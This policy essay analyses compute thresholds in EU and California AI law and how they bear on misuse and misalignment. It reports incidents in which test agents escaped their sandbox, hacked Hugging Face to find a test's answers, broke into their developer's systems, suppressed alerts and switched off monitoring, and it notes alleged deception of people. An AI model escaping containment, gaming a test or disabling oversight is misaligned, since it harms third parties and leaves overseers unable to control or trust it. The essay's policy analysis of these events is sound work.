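Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss of $10 billion. A reporting duty that costs $1 million and prevents 1 per cent of the loss is worthwhile if p is above 1 per cent. A ban that costs $1 billion and prevents the whole loss is worthwhile only if p is above 10 per cent. Someone who fears only misuse and puts p at 2 per cent would support reporting but oppose the ban, while someone who also fears misalignment and puts p at 20 per cent would support both. They can agree on the reporting duty without agreeing on how likely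 a disaster is or what would cause it.

But the filter postpones some of their disagreement. To assess misuse, testers can ask how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. To assess misalignment, they also need to know what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm, and whether it behaves the same way outside the test. A capability threshold covers only part of that question. The European threshold can also be burdensome, since providers must reduce risks as well as study them. Heim and Koessler think the code of practice should therefore base the required measures on test results rather than on crossing 10^25 FLOP alone.

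### How many models will cross the threshold

A compute threshold is useful only if it leaves officials with a manageable number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute used to train and run AI models. They had two estimates of its growth, 3.4-fold a year from one source and 6.3-fold from historical data, and gave the lower one three times as much weight, which yields about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that training released models would take 40 per cent of this compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of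 it. The largest model's share has varied a lot, so they let it range from 5 to 50 per cent. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, and each range below covers the middle 90 per cent of the results.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
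| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its ranges. This is only modest support, because they built the model with data from the same years. Their database also leaves out less notable models, so the medians are probably too low. But some of the models they count will fall outside the Act, for instance because the developer never offers them in Europe.

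There seems to be no reliable public count for late 2026. In April 2025 the research group Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, six of them released in the previous two months. If developers had kept releasing three a month, the total would be about 90 by the end of 2026, well within the forecast range. The number above 10^26 FLOP is harder to judge. IT之家 reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with less compute than that, so the number of very large models may not be growing as fast as total computing power.

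Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date. If it covered only models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, about 14 to 16 new models would cross it each year through 2028. That might satisfy someone who mainly fears losing control of the most advanced systems, but a fixed threshold would better address concerns about misuse. A regulator that keeps a fixed threshold needs to either hire more staff or reduce the duties on older models.

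### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025 to models put on the market from then on, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models and require providers to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A 2026 law that postponed other parts of the Act did not change these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about two models above the threshold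 for each member of staff by the end of the year.

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal discussions with providers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the computer systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In October the Office was looking into both developers, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reached (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month.

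The first major test of the Act therefore concerns what AI systems did more than what malicious users did with them. Yet the Commission has not had to decide whether the agents had goals. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in November it asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Officials could have asked the same questions after an attack by human hackers. But the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which matters especially to people who fear misalignment.

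Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop ways to verify these, including the compute figures. Without such checks, the Commission relies largely on developers to report when they have crossed the threshold.

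## California's threshold and the incident it did not cover

Since January 2026, California has required developers of very large models to report serious safety incidents. That July, AI agents OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's computers, but state officials said the event did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's revoked executive order, but the amount of training compute was probably not the reason the incident fell outside the reporting requirement.

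### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, guard against theft and have a way to shut the model down completely, known as a "kill switch". The bill would also have banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

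Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He warned that people might therefore feel safer than they were. This is a strong objection to any law that treats size as proof of danger, but SB 1047 did so only in part. Size determined who had to prepare a plan, while the ban on release depended on an assessment of the particular model.

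Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), outlined an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, and that a law can ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and the state checks what they say.

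Wiener also wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, which Newsom had criticised, but dropped most of the earlier bill's demanding duties, including the kill switch, compulsory audits and the ban on releasing risky models. This fits Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light consequences to a crude measure.

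### Whom SB 53 covers and what they must do

The California Department of Technology sets out three definitions that decide who has duties under the law.

- A frontier model is a general-purpose ("foundation") model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes that the developer makes later.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to train one.
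- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it does not measure the risk of misuse or misalignment. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no product yet would also be exempt, however capable its models were.

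All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it, and must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public may not see them. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

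SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
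- evade the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is a misuse concern, and evading control is a misalignment concern. An unsupervised cyberattack could be either, depending on whether anyone had asked for it. Every item describes a model's behavior, so the legislators did not need to decide what its goals are.

Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. The shorter deadline helps only with events that count as incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning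 in 2028. An auditor might notice that a company's test environment is insecure before anything escapes from it.

### What happened in July 2026

The fullest official account of the incident is the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in November. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models were supposed to stay inside a closed research environment, but they reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. No person had ordered the attack, and OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

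The complaint puts the number of agents at about 700, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

Bonta treats the attack as the result of a company's carelessness with a hazardous product. He dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson spoke instead of "misaligned model activity" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Yet Bonta's complaint also alleges that the models often deceive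 people and take destructive steps to finish their tasks, which is close to what someone worried about misaligned agents would say.

The behaviour fits the usual definition of a goal-directed system, because the agents kept pursuing an outcome despite barriers. But that outcome was success on a test that OpenAI had set, so the incident is good evidence that such systems can persist in a task beyond what their developers allow, and much weaker evidence that they have aims of their own that outlast the task.

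### Why the law did not apply

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that by early September the state had said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" could refer to the compute line or to the seriousness of the event. The state has not publicly explained why the attack did not meet it, so the reason has to be inferred from the law's wording.

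Compute is a possible reason, because a developer has to report incidents that involve its frontier models, and a model counts as one only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI does not normally publish the training compute of its leading models, and an experimental model might not have reached the threshold yet. The threshold may have mattered more for Anthropic, which disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards and used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its 2026 models.

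The models were also unreleased. This affects some of SB 53's duties, since developers publish information about a model only when they release it, but it probably doesn't affect the rules on incidents. The definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a model as well as deploying it, and the duty to summarise risks from internal use would make little sense if the law didn't cover unreleased models.

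The definition of a critical safety incident is the most likely obstacle. It covers four kinds of event.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July 2026 attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No: the attack was on Hugging Face's systems, and there were no reported injuries |
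| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No: the reported harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Control was lost, but there were no reported injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

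Three of the four kinds of incident require serious harm. Under the statute, a loss of control that damages only property must reach the catastrophic scale to count. News summaries can make the law sound broader. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that companies must report when loss of control leads to "injuries or damages".

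Deception is harder to rule out. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and the test measured hacking skill and was not obviously designed to make a model escape. But finding a gap in the controls is not the same as deceiving the people who built them, and officials may have doubted that the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The dispute about goals could also affect how the law is applied here, because an official who thinks of AI as a tool may see a program that ran through a gap in its controls, while one who thinks of it as an agent may see an attempt to defeat supervision.

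An event is reportable only if the model is above the compute threshold and the event meets the definition of an incident. So if the attack fitted none of the four kinds of incident, it fell outside the reporting duty, even if the models were well above 10^26 operations.

SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident if the models met the bill's tests for compute and cost. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, and Wiener has a good case on incident reporting, at least. Newsom's veto message criticised the bill for relying on size, but SB 53 also relies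 on size and defines an incident more narrowly.

### Why both sides would have wanted a report

People who see the agents as malfunctioning tools would want to know how they got out and why nobody at OpenAI noticed. People who see them as misaligned would care more about whether they hid what they were doing and whether they would do the same outside a test. Those who mainly fear misuse also have a reason to ask, because criminals might one day direct models that can break into a company's systems. A single good report could have answered most of these questions without having to say whether the models had goals.

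The public learned of the Hugging Face attack anyway, because the victim noticed and OpenAI announced it on 21 July. Other cases may have had no victim who noticed. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators full details. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by 15 states for more information.

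A rule that requires reports only after serious injury leaves out nearly all of this evidence. Suppose that 80 such incidents occur without hurting anyone, that they are independent, and that each has the same probability p of causing a death. The chance that all 80 are harmless is (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.7 per cent. Eighty harmless incidents would therefore be compatible with a risk of death of nearly 1 in 27 each time. Officials could look for common causes if they had reports of all 80, but a rule that counts only deaths would give them none. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for much the same reason.

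There is also a case for a narrow definition. If developers had to report every unexpected act by every agent, trivial reports would overwhelm officials, and companies might test their models less to have fewer incidents to report. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the main choices California faces in carrying out the law, but they also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified as serious under almost any sensible sorting rule.

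Bonta had to rely on older, more general laws instead. His suit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation of the competition law, as well as court orders making OpenAI change its practices. Neither law depends on how much compute a model used or whether it pursues goals. But a lawsuit is a slow way to obtain facts. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, issued a subpoena at the end of that month and was still complaining about missing information in mid-November. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the attack within 15 days of discovering it.

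SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which provides one other way to hold it to account. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That allegation concerns missing documents for newly released models rather than the attack.

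### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it became the first major AI laboratory to ask the state to strengthen the law, on 21 August 2026. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

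This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and it does not require that anyone be injured. Like SB 53, it describes what a model does and does not refer to its goals. However, it covers only conduct that affects another organisation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. People who fear misalignment would consider these events among the most important to report, since a system that can disable its own supervision could do great harm later. OpenAI's proposed security rules might make such events rarer, but its definition of a serious incident would not cover them.

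Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a suspicion that the request would also help OpenAI keep its lead. The technology executive Darren Kimura pointed out that large companies can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI has said that its new security measures took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The request could also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer.

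How justified the suspicion is depends on who would have the new duties. If they applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, they would fall on OpenAI's richest rivals, which can afford them. If they applied to everyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations, a smaller laboratory might have to spend much of its budget on monitoring. The state could reduce that burden by supplying secure test facilities or matching the requirements to what a model can do. OpenAI's motive is a reason to examine the details closely, but the gap in the law exists regardless of that motive.

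### The state's proposals and its review of the definitions

Newsom responded in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). One passage states that people had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products and that AI agents had worked to defeat companies' security. He thus gave both misuse and misalignment as reasons for the order. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order also revived the idea of a kill switch, which Newsom had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047.

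*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the recommendations that followed on 18 November, which would go much further than OpenAI's request. The state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training as well as before release, widen incident reporting and have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement. The proposals on reporting and training suggest that officials thought the definition of an incident was too narrow and that duties began too late. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

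The minimum standards would apply to all AI developers. If legislators take "all" literally, the compute threshold will matter less in California, and the standards will address Newsom's old objection about small but dangerous models. But the state would then have to write standards that suit both a company training the largest models and a start-up with a few chips. Independent testing of every model would be very expensive, so the state will probably keep some initial filter to decide which models to test.

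SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, the views of interested groups, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The last three criteria favour compute thresholds over tests of capability or goals.

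The yearly review covers who has to obey the law, not the definition of a critical safety incident. The Department could recommend lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic has proposed. That change would bring more models under SB 53, but a developer would still have no clear duty to report an attack like the one in July.

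## The dispute over lowering the line to 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026) disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study that linked language models' performance to compute. He now credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also says public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

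Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified in a post that the figure includes the training that follows the main run (relayed in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Outsiders can only guess which models fell below 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, thinks that several of the Opus models did and that the larger Mythos and Fable models probably did not.

A law that starts at 10^26 FLOP, as California's does, may therefore miss frontier models. Anthropic was already asking for a lower threshold. Its draft of a federal safety bill, which leaked in October, would cover large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as the EU AI Act. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language, and that it had gone to a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz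 (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's statement and considers the bill's terms far too weak. The loudest complaint about the threshold itself was that it was too low.

### Who would pay for a lower threshold

In an October post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that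 rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the argument from distance. If a developer can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, a threshold close to 10^27 would leave out some of the models that Sacks agrees the law should cover. He was measuring from the largest training runs, which are no longer a good guide to how much compute a leading model needs.

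Sacks's argument about cost, which he qualified with "eventually", holds up better. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for the computing in a 10^26 run implies about $7 million for 10^25 at the same price per operation. A start-up with 1,000 H100 chips, each sustaining the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta achieved, would reach 10^25 in about 289 days. That is a large project for a young company, but venture capital pays for such projects, and newer chips are faster.

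How much this matters depends on who else the bill exempts. Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, so a start-up would have no new duties until it grew. Anthropic has also replied that the rule would affect it more than most companies. That is plausible, since lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover many Claude models that are now exempt, whereas a rival whose models all exceed 10^26 would be unaffected. But Sacks's argument is about cost relative to revenue, and Anthropic could face more work than any other company and still gain on a smaller competitor. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million limit and 10 per cent for one with $50 million.

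A similar argument had broken out in June 2026 between Joshua Achiam, a researcher known for his work at OpenAI, and Yo Shavit, who in 2023 had proposed a way to verify training runs through the chips that perform them. Achiam attacked standards based on FLOP. Shavit argued that they protect small developers, the opposite of Sacks's complaint. If a law has no compute threshold, an official has to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate, and a small laboratory may have to hire lawyers to show that its model is not. A threshold lets most developers ignore the law. A university group with 64 H100s, for example, would need to run them continuously for more than twelve years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

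Shavit's defence holds as long as models below the threshold are fairly harmless. That depends on how quickly developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves when researchers find better network designs, cleaner data or more effective ways of training. If the compute needed for a fixed capability starts at C₀ and falls r-fold every year, then after t years it is:

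C(t) = C₀ / r^t

It has fallen tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25, when r^t = 10, which gives:

t = ln 10 / ln r

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | Time to go from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The threefold rate is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025). The fifty-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers is about fivefold a year if spread evenly over the 29 months of their data, so five or six seems reasonable. The sixtyfold rate is ten times the 2025 estimate and illustrates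 what would happen if research sped up dramatically.

President Biden set the line at 10^26 operations in October 2023. Three years later, at the sixfold rate, a developer could match the abilities of a 10^26 model from that month with less than 5 × 10^23 operations. The proposed cut to 10^25 would offset about fifteen months of progress. Congress can easily take that long to pass a bill and bring it into force.

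The calculation oversimplifies by using the same r for training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented figures, one network design saves only a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but a factor of 4 at 10^25. A rate measured on large models would then overstate how fast small developers catch up, and the required compute would fall more slowly as it got smaller. The last column of the table is therefore least reliable where its figures are smallest.

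The estimates also rest on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Nobody has measured r for the abilities that worry officials most, such as giving useful help with a pathogen. These abilities may depend more on whether the training data included the relevant papers than on better algorithms.

The compute needed for a given ability may also be falling from a high starting point. backslashN read Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods cut the requirement by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to reproduce it. Both of his figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound, since the newest abilities can still require a lot of compute when last year's no longer do.

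### Two effects of efficiency

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown drew that distinction in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More efficient computing has an access effect, because more people can afford to train a model to a given level, and a performance effect, because a developer with the same budget can train a better model. The companies with the most compute also benefit, so they tend to reach new abilities first, and those abilities later spread to everyone else. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should get information from the biggest developers about upcoming abilities, and use the delay to prepare for dangerous ones becoming widely available.

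Developers with little compute do a lot to speed up the access effect. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that start-ups, academics and Chinese companies under American export controls have an obvious reason to use less compute, and that many of the methods they develop are free to read.

Because of the access effect, a threshold meant to prevent misuse has to fall, by a factor of r each year according to the formula above. The performance effect matters more to people who fear losing control of the most capable systems, and who would let the threshold rise with the largest training runs.

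Suppose that both thresholds start at 10^26 FLOP, that efficiency improves sixfold a year and that the largest runs grow fourfold a year. After two years:

- the falling threshold is 10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24
- the rising threshold is 10^26 × 4² = 1.6 × 10^27

They are then 576 times apart, and the gap grows 24-fold every year. Even if the largest runs stopped growing, the gap would still grow sixfold a year, because the falling threshold depends only on efficiency.

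Fears of misuse and misalignment correspond only roughly to the two sides of this dispute. The disagreement is sharpest between those who think danger lies in particular abilities and those who think it lies in whatever is newest. People who fear misuse also want early warning from the frontier, because new ways to misuse AI appear first in the most capable models. Some people who fear misalignment also want a falling threshold, because they worry about a fixed level of ability. If a system that can copy itself to other computers and evade pursuit is dangerous at all, it stays dangerous when a hundred companies can build it, although the defenders may by then have better systems of their own.

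As of late 2026, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP suits nearly everyone who wants a threshold at all. People concerned about misuse favor it because it is lower than 10^26, and people concerned about frontier models favor it because it covers those that turned out to need less compute than outsiders thought. This agreement is a coincidence, and once legislators have to revise the number, the two groups will have reasons to push it in opposite directions.

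### What a count of operations leaves out

Several critics think that revising the number is beside the point, because training compute is the wrong thing to measure. Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She finds little reason to think that a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and shifting, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

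One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. Their parameter counts overstate the difference in training compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B still used only about a fifth as much compute, at about 7 × 10^23 operations (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) compared with about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon (180 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens).

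Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the same month, likewise argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Like Newsom's objection to SB 1047, this argument is strongest against a law that treats size as proof of danger. If size only decides which models to test, as Heim and Koessler recommend, the critique mostly shows that some models will be misclassified. Hooker would also let thresholds change over time, but someone would still have to decide whether to raise or lower them.

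Epoch AI made a more detailed case in a 2025 article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. When European officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, so counting operations worked fairly well. The article describes three ways this method has stopped working.

Some operations now improve a model much more than others. Reasoning training rewards a model for solving problems step by step, and it lets the model use longer chains of reasoning when it answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o this kind of training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on difficult competition mathematics. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch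 AI estimates that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would hardly have raised the scores. Part of the gain came from the longer chains of reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

A compute threshold counts operations from pre-training and reasoning training equally. A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 9 × 10^23 of reasoning training would total 9.9 × 10^24, and would stay below 10^25 despite the jump in ability from the reasoning training.

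Developers also use compute in ways that a total may leave out. They train separate reward models to grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the quality of the grading strongly affects what that model learns. They also use existing models to write, sort and improve training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took about a quarter as much compute as was budgeted for pre-training, which is unusually high. Biden's order did not count this compute, though the European rules do, and distillation creates a similar gap.

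The last problem is that a model can become more capable after training without any additional training compute. A programming tool such as Claude Code gives a model access to files and software and lets it run the code it writes, so the model can do things it could not do alone.

Epoch AI notes that governments could keep lowering the threshold if the only change were that pre-training had become more efficient. But the mix of methods is changing, and nobody knows how much capability each method yields per operation or how the methods work in combination. A formula for updating 10^25 would need those figures. Epoch AI does not recommend giving up on compute, partly because the most capable models will probably continue to come from the companies that spend the most. Developers close to the threshold will also look for lawful ways to stay below it, as with any number in a law.

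### Compute spent after training

The largest gap may be inference compute. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of inference compute in *More compute, more capability*. The researchers ran AI agents on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and health care. Testers usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, but the researchers raised the limit step by step and recorded what the agents could do at each level.

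In cybersecurity, the agents' success rose steadily with the token budget. They solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results in software engineering by about 25 per cent. Results in mathematics and academic subjects improved by about 22 per cent with a limit of 5 million tokens. Extra tokens made no difference on the health-care questions, because every model reached its best score within the usual budget.

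The researchers also compared the number of tokens an agent needed with the time a skilled person would take on 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks. Token use grew with task length at a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that is twice as long. A low token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and models could complete it only with a limit of at least 30 million tokens.

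AISI summarises each model's ability as a time horizon, which here means the human working time needed for tasks that the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of it. But results vary widely around these trends, and newer models did worse than older ones on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set.

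These budgets are tiny compared with the compute used in training. At 2N operations per token, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 4 × 10^19 operations to process 50 million tokens, not counting the extra work that long passages require. Someone could make about 250,000 such attempts before using 10^25 operations. A twentyfold increase in the compute used to run a model, which no training threshold counts, can thus take it from two-hour hacking tasks to fourteen-hour ones.

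This means that the risk of misuse can grow after a model's release. As tokens get cheaper, criminals can afford longer attempts with a model that officials have already examined. The gains are probably uneven. AISI suggests that they are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. Extra tokens may therefore help a hacker much more than a would-be bioterrorist, who gets slow and unreliable feedback from a laboratory.

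The place to look for misalignment is inside the developer, because the company that trained a model can give its own agents larger inference budgets than almost any customer could pay for, and can do so before release. Neither group can tell from the number of training operations whether this is happening. But large amounts of inference require many chips, so governments could in principle detect it by monitoring data centres, though not through a threshold on training.

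### Two thresholds, or a test

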